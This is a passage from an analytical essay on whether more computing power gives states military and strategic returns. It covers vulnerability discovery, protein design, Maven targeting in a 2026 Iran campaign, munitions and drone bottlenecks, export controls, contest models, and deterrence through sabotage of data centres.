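If there are N flaws and the defender repairs a fraction f of those it finds, the number of usable flaws peaks when each side has found N / (2f) of them. When f is less than half, that peak lies beyond N, so more searching by both sides helps the attacker until every flaw is found. The November repair rate for the flaws Anthropic reported was roughly one in eight. On that figure alone, equal increases in compute for searching would keep favouring attackers, and the defender would gain more from hiring people to make repairs.

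That conclusion is too pessimistic for software as a whole. Many of the reported flaws were recent, and maintainers will repair some of them later. Large companies with paid staff probably repair a much higher share. The two sides' discoveries may also overlap more than the model assumes, particularly if both use similar AI models, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that overlap favours the defender. The Glasswing data contain hints of overlap. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) reports that many findings duplicated the company's other findings, and VulnCheck found that maintainers had repaired some flaws before Anthropic reported them. However, duplicates within one company's searches are only weak evidence about what a rival would find.

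The 2026 figures fit the early part of the curve better than the late part. Monthly disclosures doubled between January and August, so defenders do not seem to be running out of flaws to find. But Google's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation mainly to attackers using flaws that were already public, before everyone had installed the fixes. The model leaves this out because it assumes that a flaw stops being dangerous as soon as the defender finds it. The figures therefore can't confirm the predicted shift in the defender's favour, but they suggest that any such shift will depend on how quickly people fix software and install the updates.

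Governments also influence the repair rate, because an agency that finds a flaw can report it or keep it secret for use against an opponent. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard University, warns that secret stockpiles of flaws leave a country's own infrastructure open to attack. In the model, a government that keeps its discoveries secret lowers f for every system its citizens share with the opponent.

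### Protein design and the laboratory

Software can test code in seconds, but researchers have to make a protein before they can be sure it works. Proteins are chains of amino acids whose sequence determines how they fold and what they do. Armed forces are interested in designed proteins for uses such as sensors and medical treatments, though most of the research is civilian.

Protein language models learn from natural sequences by predicting missing pieces, much as ordinary language models learn from text. At first, making the models larger clearly helped. Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic-level protein structure with a language model*, trained models with 8 million to 15 billion parameters and found that larger ones captured protein structure better.

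Later studies found much smaller gains from larger models on practical tasks. In *Medium-sized protein language models perform well at transfer learning on realistic datasets*, Vieira, Handojo and Wilke (2025) found that models with around 600 million parameters predicted the properties of proteins almost as well as one with 15 billion. In *Have We Hit the Scaling Wall for Protein Language Models?*, Notin (2025) compared models' predictions of how mutations change proteins with laboratory measurements, and found that performance stopped improving at about 1 to 4 billion parameters.

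A likely reason is that a larger model gets better at predicting which sequences exist in nature, which is only partly the same as predicting which ones work. Natural sequences also reflect common ancestry and the species that biologists happened to study. More compute then improves the score on something other than the real goal, as with the faulty test in the earlier example.

Larger models still seem to be better at generating new proteins. In *Scaling unlocks broader generation and deeper functional understanding of proteins*, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 46 billion parameters. In laboratory tests, the larger models could produce viable proteins from a wider range of families. They also improved more when the researchers trained them further on laboratory results. Whether protein models have stopped improving with size therefore depends on the task, and laboratory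 data can make additional compute useful again.

Many designed proteins have to bind to a particular target, such as part of a virus. To be useful, they usually also have to be stable, safe and possible to manufacture.

The hit rate, the share of designs that bind, determines how much laboratory work better designs can save. Suppose each design independently has a 0.1% chance of binding. A laboratory would need to test about 2,300 designs to have a 90% chance of at least one success. At a hit rate of 10%, it would need to test only 22. Raising the rate from 10% to 50% would cut the number only to four. Laboratories commonly test 96 samples on one plate, so this second improvement might save no time.

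Once hit rates are that high, laboratory testing probably limits how fast a project moves. Suppose a computer takes one day to produce a batch of designs and the laboratory takes three weeks to make and test them. Making the computer ten times as fast would shorten each round by less than 5%, while halving the laboratory time would shorten it by almost half. More compute could still speed up the whole project if better designs meant fewer rounds, which could matter a great deal for difficult targets with very low hit rates. For easier targets, a government would get faster results by paying for more laboratory equipment and staff, whose measurements would also provide better training data for the next model.

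## From computing power to results in war

Designing proteins faster helps little if the laboratory still needs three weeks to test them, and military operations also have slow physical steps. To strike a target, a force needs a sensor that can detect it, a correct identification, a decision to attack, a weapon, and an aircraft, ship or launcher to deliver it. The scarcest of these limits the number of strikes.

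### Ten times the targets

Suppose a force finds 100 targets a day and has munitions for 150 strikes, so it makes 100 strikes. If AI raises the number of targets found to 1,000 a day, the force can make only 150 strikes, so ten times as many targets produce 1.5 times as many strikes. More computing power would then add no strikes, while each extra munition would add one. This is an elasticity of substitution of zero in the formula used earlier for research.

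The longer list still has some value, because the force can choose from it. Suppose one target in ten, such as a missile launcher, is worth ten points and the rest are worth one each. The original 100 strikes hit 10 launchers and 90 other targets, for 190 points. With 1,000 targets to choose from, the force can use 150 strikes to hit 100 launchers and 50 other targets, for 1,050 points, or 5.5 times the original score. If the force can't tell which targets are launchers, 150 strikes chosen at random score only 285.

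Checking can also become the slowest step. Twenty people on 12-hour shifts work 240 hours a day in total. They can spend 2 hours and 24 minutes on each of 100 targets, but only about 14 minutes on each of 1,000. They could save time by checking only the 150 targets they plan to strike, but they would have to pick those 150 from unchecked entries.

Striking faster also uses up the weapons sooner. If the force starts with 3,000 weapons and receives 10 a day, it can keep up 100 strikes a day for 33 days or 150 a day for 21. Either way, it makes between 3,200 and 3,300 strikes in total. Striking sooner helps a lot against launchers that are about to fire, but much less in a war that lasts nine months.

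### Maven and the strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel began a large air and missile campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. The American part, Operation Epic Fury, relied on the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the software company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how staff use it. AI models search satellite and drone images and label each possible target with a yellow box. A person reviews the label, compares the aircraft and missiles that could reach the target, orders a strike and watches the result. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine separate systems.

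Some of this work would be impossible without software. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images, so keeping up would have taken about 31,000 analysts working every day of the year.

Maven also greatly reduces the number of people needed for targeting. In Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. The comparison does not show that the smaller team could hit more targets. A senior official said in September that more than 100,000 personnel now use the system (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

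US Central Command, which ran the campaign, published running totals of targets struck. The table shows three of these totals. Vision of Humanity gives the counts for the first day and for 9 April, and Mobility Engineering Technology's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury* gives the count after about ten days.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
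| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rest of the first ten days | 4,000 | 440 |
| Following month | 8,000 | 270 |

CSIS calls the first day's total ten times what was possible before Maven. The total also depended on how many aircraft, ships and missiles were in place, so Maven was not the only cause. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), citing the Washington Post, gives AI only part of the credit. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools could do in seconds work that once took hours or days, but DefenseScoop noted that he did not name the systems.

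The strike rate fell by almost three-quarters. If the speed of AI analysis had set the pace, the rate should have held steady or risen as staff gained practice. Planners had presumably prepared many of the first day's targets before the war, and crews need to rest and rearm. Worthwhile targets may also have become scarce. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports, citing Axios's sources, that in July Cooper told the White House and military leaders that the target list "had been mostly exhausted". His reported remark could mean that few targets were left, in which case more searching would have achieved little, or that the remaining ones were well hidden, in which case better sensors or analysis might still have helped.

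The strikes did not settle the war. O'Connor reported in late November that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and that the Strait of Hormuz was effectively blockaded. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told him that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. The outcome supports that criticism, but it does not show that AI made the war go worse, because nobody knows how it would have gone without AI.

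### The missiles behind the strikes

CSIS estimated that American forces used more than 850 Tomahawk cruise missiles, more than 1,000 air-launched JASSM missiles and between 1,060 and 1,430 Patriot interceptors in the 39-day campaign, according to Fox News. The stockpile numbers are classified, but people familiar with them told CNN that the CSIS figures were close, The Jerusalem Post reported. The Tomahawks used were roughly 30% of the American stock. Each Tomahawk costs about $2.6 million and takes about four years to deliver, according to Small Wars Journal's *The U.S. Munitions Problem* (2026).

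Even if every long-range Tomahawk and JASSM missile hit a different target, they would account for only about one in seven of the 13,000 strikes. American forces switched to cheaper, shorter-range munitions once they controlled the air, according to CSIS's *War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request*. A single limit of 150 strikes is therefore too simple for this war, because a force can run out of missiles for well-defended targets while it still has plenty of bombs for poorly defended ones.

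Interceptors, which shoot down incoming missiles and drones, seem to have been the tightest limit. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026), the Department of Defense moved weapons from Asia and Europe to the Middle East, but President Trump still reportedly called off a major attack in July because there were too few interceptors. If that report is right, a longer list of targets would not have prevented the cancellation.

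Later reports on munition stocks disagree. In August, sources told CBS News that the United States had used nearly all its long-range missiles (*U.S. has used nearly all its stockpile of long-range missiles*). On 10 November, Park (2026) found in *Munition Inventories* that some stocks were in good shape and only a few were critically short. The CBS sources may have meant a narrower group of missiles than the CSIS estimates cover, and fighting had continued after April.

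Zengerle (2026), in *White House asks Congress for $87.6 billion, mostly for Iran war*, reports that the White House asked in June for $21 billion for munitions and the factories that make them. The request is a poor measure of what the war used up. CSIS attributes only $7.6 billion of it to wartime use and thinks much of the rest may be for other regions, such as the Pacific. But the war consumed about $24 billion of seven major munitions in its first seven weeks, according to a Fortune calculation cited by John (2026) in *The Iran war drained U.S. missile stocks needed to deter China*.

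Money alone cannot refill munitions stocks quickly. CSIS expected restocking to take one to four years, and in November the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Department of War had no overall plan linking production and funding to its total needs. In April the department had asked for $47.0 billion for munitions in the same package as the $46.0 billion for AI infrastructure. In the invented example, the next dollar should clearly go to munitions, but the real choice is harder because missiles ordered today may not arrive until the war is over.

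### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, puts it at more than 170 deaths. Klare cites a New York Times report in which US officials said an investigation had found the United States responsible. By late November the Department of Defense had not published its findings.

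Media reports have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Without the investigation's findings, outsiders cannot tell whether AI picked out the school, or whether staff without AI would have caught the mistake. If the intelligence was out of date, a recent photograph or a phone call might have corrected it, but more compute would not have.

Armed forces also make such mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that copies current practice can speed up this kind of error. In the invented example, a force that goes from 100 to 150 strikes a day must cut its error rate by a third to keep the number of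 mistakes the same.

To judge AI's effect on errors, researchers would need error rates for similar strikes with and without it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars into early American use of AI targeting in Somalia, is the closest attempt. It found no evidence that the technology reduced civilian harm. According to its title, harm increased when AI arrived, but the timing alone does not prove that AI was the cause. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). That could easily happen at the example's 14 minutes per target, but Central Command has not published how long its staff spent on each one.

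### How compute can ease other shortages

The bottleneck example treats the supply of weapons and aircraft as fixed, but better software can increase both. Suppose 60 of an air force's 100 aircraft are fit to fly. If software that predicts which parts will fail lets crews have replacements ready, and this raises the number to 72, the force can fly 20% more missions without buying an aircraft. The gains end once all 100 aircraft are fit to fly. The Department of War listed AI for maintenance and manufacturing among several projects that would share $500 million, about 1% of what it wanted for AI infrastructure. The new centres could also run such software, so the true share of spending that supports maintenance and manufacturing may be larger.

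Better targeting can also save interceptors, because every launcher destroyed on the ground leaves fewer missiles to shoot down. CSIS notes that Iranian launches fell sharply after the first few days and that American forces then needed fewer interceptors. This drop is probably the best evidence from the Iran campaign for the military value of compute, but nobody has published how much of it came from AI, and Iran may also have been saving its missiles.

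Logistics is a third way for computing power to affect results in war. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that during the war, technical specialists worked beside staff at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies, and built dozens of prototype apps. They worked quickly, but the number of apps is weak evidence of how much cargo arrived sooner. Better planning can get a missile from Asia to the Gulf faster, but the move still leaves one fewer missile in Asia.

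Planning also depends on accurate records. John reports that the GAO found the department did not regularly check its central munitions data against the services' own inventories. If the database lists 200 missiles at a depot that holds 120, a planning program will assign 80 missiles that do not exist, however much compute it uses.

Cheap electronics can also help make weapons cheaper. The Department of War requested $1.8 billion for 685 Tomahawks, or $2.6 million each including support costs. It also requested $300 million to buy up to 1,000 low-cost cruise missiles and expand their production, which is $300,000 each if it gets all 1,000. At that price, one Tomahawk costs as much as eight or nine low-cost missiles. The two weapons are not equivalent, and cheaper chips can explain only part of the price difference, because engines, airframes and warheads also cost money. According to *There’s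 no shortcut to replenish US munitions stockpiles* (Novelly and Williams, 2026), experts do not expect low-cost weapons to fix the US munitions shortage immediately.

### Small chips in drones

Ukrainian drones with onboard navigation are the best case for putting compute inside the weapon. According to CSIS's interviews, the navigation module raised the share of drones reaching their target from about 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, 150 drones would reach about 22 targets without the module and about 112 with it. A data centre that found ten times as many targets would not change either number, but the module eases the shortage of weapons because each one achieves more.

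At these rates, a drone with the module reaches five times as many targets, so the module is worth buying as long as the improved drone costs less than five times as much as the plain one. After that, even a perfect chip could only raise the success rate from 75% to 100%, which would let drones reach a third more targets. The returns to onboard compute are therefore very high at first but then fall sharply, at least until the enemy changes its defences.

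*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes Ukrainian forces running models with millions of parameters on Nvidia's small Jetson Orin computers. It estimates that a Jetson Orin has about a fourteenth of the computing power of an H200, a data-centre accelerator.

The US request for drones in fiscal 2027 was $53.6 billion, somewhat more than for AI infrastructure. The Department of War divides the request as follows.

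| Purpose | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unmanned aircraft, boats and ground vehicles | $16.9 billion | 31% |
| Defence against enemy drones | $14.4 billion | 27% |
| Supplying drone forces under attack | $13.5 billion | 25% |
| Software that lets drones work together | $4.5 billion | 8% |
| Operators, training and exercises | $4.3 billion | 8% |

Less than a third of the money would buy drones, and the department gives no figure for the chips inside them. It wanted almost as much for supply as for drones, so its planners seem to expect complements such as supply to limit what drones can do.

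The totals in DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* imply that funding requests rose about fourfold, from $16.5 billion to more than $70 billion. The 24,070% increase reported in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* is misleading as a measure of drone spending because it covers only the budget of the group in charge, and other offices were already buying drones. The $53.6 billion depended on the same unpassed reconciliation bill as the AI infrastructure.

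Putting a first small chip on a drone almost certainly does more per dollar than another data centre to help hit a target that someone has already found. Some of the evidence comes from people who sell the chips, but even half the reported gain would justify the purchase. A drone module cannot sort a day of satellite images, though, and someone has to train the model that runs on it. An armed force whose drones still lack onboard navigation should probably buy the modules first. Once most of its drones have them, the choice is much less clear.

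### When the model misreads the picture

Extra inference compute may do little for a recognition system that misreads a blurred image at the start, because the system can reason at length from the same mistake.

Adding another sensor can help more. Suppose an area contains 50 missile launchers and 10,000 ordinary lorries. A recognition system finds 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the lorries, so it reports about 48 launchers and 100 lorries, and about two-thirds of its alarms are false. If the system counts only vehicles that a second sensor with the same error rates also flags, about 45 launchers and one lorry remain. This assumes the two sensors make unrelated mistakes, but a decoy built to look like a launcher on both camera and radar could fool both.

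### Delay, jamming and attacks on data centres

A drone that depends on a distant data centre also needs a working radio link. If video travels through a high-orbit satellite and the command comes back the same way, the journey alone takes about half a second. A drone flying at 30 metres a second covers 15 metres in that time, enough to miss a vehicle. Satellites in lower orbits shorten the delay, and half a second does not matter for planning the next day's strikes.

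Jamming is a bigger problem, because an enemy transmitter can drown out the link. Extra compute in the data centre cannot replace the lost connection. A drone with its own chip can keep following the target after the signal is gone, which is a large part of the chip's value in Ukraine. Some drones there avoid jamming without AI, because they receive the operator's commands through a long fibre-optic cable instead of by radio.

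Data centres are also large, fixed buildings that need a lot of electricity, so they are hard to hide. The AI infrastructure plan includes regional centres abroad next to military commands, which would shorten delays but put some centres within range of enemy missiles. The war with Iran shows the danger to such sites, as the Washington Post identified 228 destroyed structures at American bases, according to CSIS. The drone request includes money to protect more than 250 sites.

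Splitting computing power between several sites reduces the risk of losing all of it. If an attack has a 20% chance of disabling any one site, a force with a single centre has the same chance of losing all its compute. With five equal centres and independent attacks, that chance falls to about 0.03%, although the force still loses a fifth of its compute on average. But one large attack could hit several sites, and each site needs its own power and guards. Copies of a finished model can be stored elsewhere, so an attack on a training centre mostly delays future models. Losing a centre that runs models for current operations would disrupt those operations immediately.

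The plan's containers of computing equipment for use in the field are smaller and easier to move than a data centre, and they can keep working when long-distance links fail. But they still need power, cooling and protection close to the fighting.

### The "LLM Mirage"

Gupta and Reddie think American policy relies on a mistaken belief that the risk from an AI system depends mainly on how much compute went into building it. They call this belief the "LLM Mirage," after large language models. For example, President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute, and export controls target the fastest chips.

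Their main evidence is that weapons often need very little compute. Besides the Ukrainian drones, they cite Zhousidun, a Chinese dataset built to train models to find radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. A developer with the right images could train such a model using far less compute than any threshold. They also point out that Chinese companies trained leading language models, such as DeepSeek-R1, on chips that the export rules allowed.

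They also argue that because the government never defined which harmful uses it wanted to prevent, officials could easily move the thresholds when commercial priorities changed. In 2025 the Commerce Department announced the end of a broad set of chip and model controls within four months of issuing them, citing the burden on industry and diplomacy. That December, the administration allowed sales of H200 accelerators to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

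Gupta and Reddie instead want the government to test what a system can do. A test of target recognition, for instance, would measure how well a model finds vehicles when the sensor is damaged or the enemy is jamming it, and would record the data and hardware used. Officials would then set limits on chips, software or data based on the results.

The examples show convincingly that a little compute can be enough for a dangerous capability in narrow weapons tasks, but they don't show how much a lot of compute adds to other capabilities. Cyber operations are the strongest counterexample, although Gupta and Reddie include them among the threats that compute controls miss. In AISI's tests, models got further through a simulated attack when they could use more tokens, and a small chip running a drone model could not have done that work.

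DeepSeek's success with permitted chips is weaker evidence against the value of more compute than it seems. Those chips still supply compute, and DeepSeek used a great deal of it to train a leading model. The case shows that the export limit was set at the wrong level, or that better methods had made each chip more useful, but DeepSeek might still have gained from having more chips.

Large language models are also used in targeting itself. According to CSIS, an unnamed official at the agency that analyses American satellite images claimed that the models made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The claim is unverified and concerns speed, not accuracy or targets destroyed. Even if it is right, faster targeting would help little whenever weapons were the slowest step.

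Compute limits are also easier to enforce, because officials can count accelerators at a border far more easily than they can find a dataset of ship photographs. Capability tests, by contrast, require their designers to anticipate which tasks will be dangerous. The best models at first failed to complete the attack on AISI's industrial network, but a newer model completed all of it within months, so a rule based on the earlier result would soon have been out of date.

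Gupta and Reddie would keep compute limits where tests support them, so the remaining disagreement is about which military tasks keep improving with compute. Researchers could settle some of it by experiment, for example by training models to recognise camouflaged vehicles, first increasing compute with the data fixed and then adding data with compute fixed. If accuracy levelled off on hardware the size of a drone module, limits on large accelerators would do little to keep that capability from a rival.

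## Rivalry between states and the demand for compute

Because military power is relative, a state may keep buying compute after the absolute returns have shrunk. A weather service can stop buying faster machines when better forecasts no longer justify the cost, but an armed force also has to consider its opponent. A drone chip that beats last year's jammers may be useless against this year's. A state that restricts a rival's supply of accelerators is likewise protecting its lead, regardless of how much compute it has itself.

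### Two equal states

Economists study this kind of competition with contest success functions, and the most common one comes from Gordon Tullock. If one state has x units of compute and its rival has y, the first state's chance of winning is:

chance = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

Only the ratio of the two amounts matters, so if both states double their compute, their chances stay the same. Suppose the prize is worth V to each state and a unit of compute costs c. Each state buys until the last unit adds just as much to its expected winnings as it costs, which happens when:

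c × x = r × V × chance × (1 − chance)

Equal states have an even chance, so the right-hand side becomes rV/4. Each state spends that amount and buys rV/(4c) units.

In a hypothetical contest between two states, the prize is worth $100 billion, accelerators cost $25,000 each, and r equals 1. Each state buys a million accelerators for $25 billion. If the price halves, each buys two million, still spends $25 billion and still has an even chance of winning, so neither benefits from the cheaper chips. The price elasticity of demand is exactly one.

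The number r, often called decisiveness, describes how reliably the side with more compute wins. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) explains it as the absence of noise. Luck and human error often outweigh an advantage in compute when r is low, but rarely do when it is high.

| r | Chance of winning with twice the rival's compute | With ten times | Spending by each of two equal states |
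|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 76% | 12.5% of the prize |
| 1 | 67% | 91% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 99% | 50% |

When r is above 1, doubling a state's compute more than doubles its odds. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls this a "rich-rewarding" contest. When r is 2, the two states together spend the full value of the prize. When r is above 2, each would lose money on average by taking part, so the result no longer holds. The formulas in Corchón's *The theory of contests* also cover more than two rivals. When r is 1, adding a third equal state would raise total spending from half the prize's value to two-thirds of it, though each state would spend a little less.

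The states in the example would do better to buy nothing and split the prize. Each would then get $50 billion, instead of the $25 billion left after paying for its chips. Garfinkel and Skaperdas doubt that rivals can easily keep such a bargain, because no higher authority enforces it. Each state would also be strongly tempted to cheat, since a single accelerator would win the whole prize against a rival that had none.

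Diminishing returns affect spending through r. Suppose military capability grows only as the tenth root of compute, so that ten times the compute makes a force 26% more capable. If the odds of winning rose in proportion to capability, r would be 0.1 and each state would spend 2.5% of the prize. In some contests, though, a small edge nearly always wins, as when an aircraft can fire first because its missile has a slightly longer range. If the odds rose with the tenth power of capability, r would be back to 1. Each state would then spend $25 billion on compute that made it only slightly stronger in absolute terms.

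Rivalry has less effect on demand for compute once capability nears a limit, because neither side can then gain much of an edge. If capability equals x / (1 + x), where x is the amount of compute a state has, it can never exceed 1. When both states are already close to that limit, cutting the price of compute to a quarter leads each to buy about twice as much and spend about half as much.

The result for two equal states depends on the assumption that success is determined by the ratio of the two sides' efforts. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, Hirshleifer pointed out that success may depend on the difference between their efforts instead. Two million accelerators against one million would then be a far bigger advantage than 2,000 against 1,000, although the ratio is the same. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that their basic model has no stable pair of purchases under the usual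 difference formula.

Nobody knows the value of r for compute. In 2006 Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates for any kind of weapon. Researchers have since fitted contest functions to records of seventeenth-century and Second World War battles, but the resulting estimates are a poor guide to compute. V is just as hard to observe. It rises when leaders grow more afraid of each other, and if it doubles, spending doubles at any price.

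### When one side pays more for its chips

Suppose export controls force one of the states to pay 50% more for each accelerator, perhaps because it has to buy from smugglers. The two states still spend as much as each other, which Corchón shows is true of any two rivals who value the prize equally and whose chances depend only on the ratio of their efforts. With r at 1, each spends $24 billion. The favoured state gets 960,000 accelerators and the other gets 640,000, so the favoured state's chance of winning rises to 60%, and it stays at 60% if prices later halve for both.

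These figures become less reliable when r is high. In *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026) find that a single contest is guaranteed to have one stable pair of purchases, however unequal the states' costs, only if r is at most 1. If the states compete in three fields at once and the prize depends on how many each wins, the limit falls to one-half. Above these limits, the state with more expensive chips may do best by giving up or by making its purchases unpredictable.

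Controls can also cap the number of chips a rival can get, whatever it pays. If the rival in the example could get only 250,000 accelerators, the favoured state would do best to buy 750,000, a quarter fewer than before the controls, and its chance would rise to 75%. Effective controls could therefore reduce the favoured state's own military demand for compute.

That advantage may not last. A state cut off from foreign chips has a strong reason to build its own factories, and Ding and Dafoe warn that export restrictions often slow innovation in the country that imposes them. A poorer state can also compensate by devoting a larger share of its resources to the contest. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model, two states fight over their combined output, and the poorer one arms as heavily as the richer one because it has less to lose by producing less. With r at 1, states with resources of 250 and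 150 would each put 100 into arms, which is 40% of the richer state's resources and two-thirds of the poorer state's.

### Could a lead become decisive?

Some writers expect AI to make compute far more decisive than anything in the table. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) defines a decisive strategic advantage as superiority great enough to dominate the rest of the world militarily and economically. The argument is that once AI takes over AI research, the leader's models would improve faster than anyone else's, and a small gap would widen until rivals could not close it. The leader would then use its models to design and operate new weapons, and disarm its rivals with little harm to itself.

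If this is right, even a small early lead is worth almost any sacrifice. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks "a lead of mere months could be decisive". They also describe an opposing view, which they call the replacement doctrine. Its supporters expect AI to take over a large share of human work but do not expect it to produce a weapon that lets one state defeat all the others.

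In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe how superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, might give one state a decisive lead. The state might use it to build a cyberweapon that destroys another's infrastructure, which would give it great power over rivals without threatening their nuclear weapons. A "strategic monopoly" would also remove the nuclear threat, for example by making it possible to find submarines or shoot down nearly all incoming missiles. They also expect chips to become a basis of economic power, because a state with more chips could run more AI workers.

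Their estimate of research speed is more modest than it first appears. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person, equal to a million human researchers. They point out that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI progress into a year. But with the elasticity of 0.5 used earlier for research, even a million times the labour would not quite double the pace without more compute for experiments.

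In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) treat it as an open question whether a state with ten times its adversary's AI compute could make scientific discoveries decisively faster. They also consider it unknown whether capability will rise gently with compute or in sudden jumps. A state that is behind has little reason to attack the leader if capability rises gently, but it may prefer to attack before the leader reaches a sudden jump.

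"Does More Computing Power Keep Paying Off for States?" predicts jumps in the returns to compute in some areas, including military planning. Suppose a supply route looks good for five moves and turns into a trap on the sixth. A planning system that looks four moves ahead will take the route, while one that looks six ahead will avoid it and can set similar traps for others. This is a good reason to think that returns could arrive suddenly, but looking two moves further can take a hundred times the compute, as it can in chess.

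OpenAI sells AI to governments and would benefit if they came to see compute as a source of national power. But the paper also warns that a state could weaken itself by investing too much in the wrong kind of AI.

### Deterrence, sabotage and copying

Nuclear weapons make a decisive advantage very hard to get. Suppose a rival has ten missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 99% chance of sinking each one before it can fire. If the chances are independent, the attacker has about a 90% chance of sinking all ten, which leaves roughly a 10% chance that a surviving submarine launches dozens of warheads. The attacker would need similar success against missiles in silos and on lorries at the same moment, without being able to practise.

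Future science could make submarines easier to find. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making research on undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030, so that a century's worth of progress happens by 2040, before the last planned Columbia-class submarine makes its first deployment. This is a scenario, not a forecast, and the submarines' owners could also use AI to hide them better.

Rivals might also attack the leader's AI projects before they succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such attacks, so they oppose a race for superintelligence. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state could bribe insiders to tamper with a model, hack a data centre's cooling system, or bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that putting a large data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total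 cost to several hundred billion dollars.

In the contest formula, destroying half of a rival's accelerators improves a state's chance as much as doubling its own, which would cost $25 billion in the example. Sabotage can be much cheaper. On 1 March 2026 Iran deliberately struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *AI Sovereignty*. The attacks caused outages across the region. But Iran was already at war, and a state at peace would have to weigh the risk of starting a war.

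A state can also recover quickly from the destruction of its chips if its compute is growing fast. If its compute triples every year, as the world's AI capacity did in 2025, and an attack destroys 90% of it, planned purchases alone restore the old level in about seven months. After a year, the state has 70% of the compute it would have had without the attack. This assumes that the chip factories survive and that the state can find buildings and electricity for the new machines.

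*Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise expects deterrence by sabotage to slow AI progress without permanently stopping it. It adds that the standoff could become more dangerous if states made their AI projects very resistant to hacking and other covert attacks, because missile strikes would then be the only threat left. The threat of attack could lower demand for compute if states avoid building data centres that would alarm their rivals, or raise it if they buy spare capacity in case they lose some.

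Copying can erase a state's lead without any attack. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Small gaps in test scores can hide larger differences on long tasks, but the narrowing fits the finding that open-weight models trail the best public ones by a few months. Most weapons take longer than that to build, so a leading state would probably need to gain its advantage through software alone.

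A lead in chips may last longer than a lead in models. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them at once, whereas making advanced chips takes factories and years of practice. Ding and Dafoe give aircraft engines as a comparable case. Chinese companies still lagged behind the best producers despite government support, because development is expensive and the skills take long to learn.

### Leading in a technology or using it widely

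The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has argued that a state gains more from spreading a technology through its economy than from inventing it first. His evidence comes from earlier industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in much of chemistry, but the United States spread machine tools through more of its industries and trained many more ordinary engineers to use them. American productivity pulled ahead over several decades.

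These cases are about long-run economic strength. They would not fit a technology that disarmed a rival within weeks, but they fit the present uses of AI much better. Ding and Dafoe had already pointed to technologies such as railways and electricity, whose benefits spread well beyond the companies that invest in them. When compute raises output in factories and offices, the extra output eventually funds armed forces too, though the gain takes years to appear and is hard to trace back to the chips.

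Some of the officials Pruet and colleagues interviewed also thought adoption would matter most. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, compared an armed force that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast: if "your jaw is wired shut, you can't eat". The paper estimates that more than five million GPUs in the United States are used for AI, enough to produce several times as much text in a day as all the books in history contain. It concludes that AI output on that scale has not yet changed the basis of national power, either because the models are too weak or because people haven't learned to use them well.

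If Ding is right, a state short of trained users should buy fewer chips and train more people. Its demand for compute may still end up higher, because every office and factory that adopts AI needs compute.

### When nuclear rivals stopped adding warheads

The Cold War is the best-known case of rivals who built far more nuclear warheads than were obviously useful and then cut back. The American figures below are declassified government totals, and the Soviet and Russian figures are outside estimates. Both exclude retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

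| | Peak | Recent figure | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31,255 in 1967 | 3,748 in 2023 | 88% |
| Soviet Union, later Russia | about 40,000 in 1986 | about 4,300 in 2025 | 89% |

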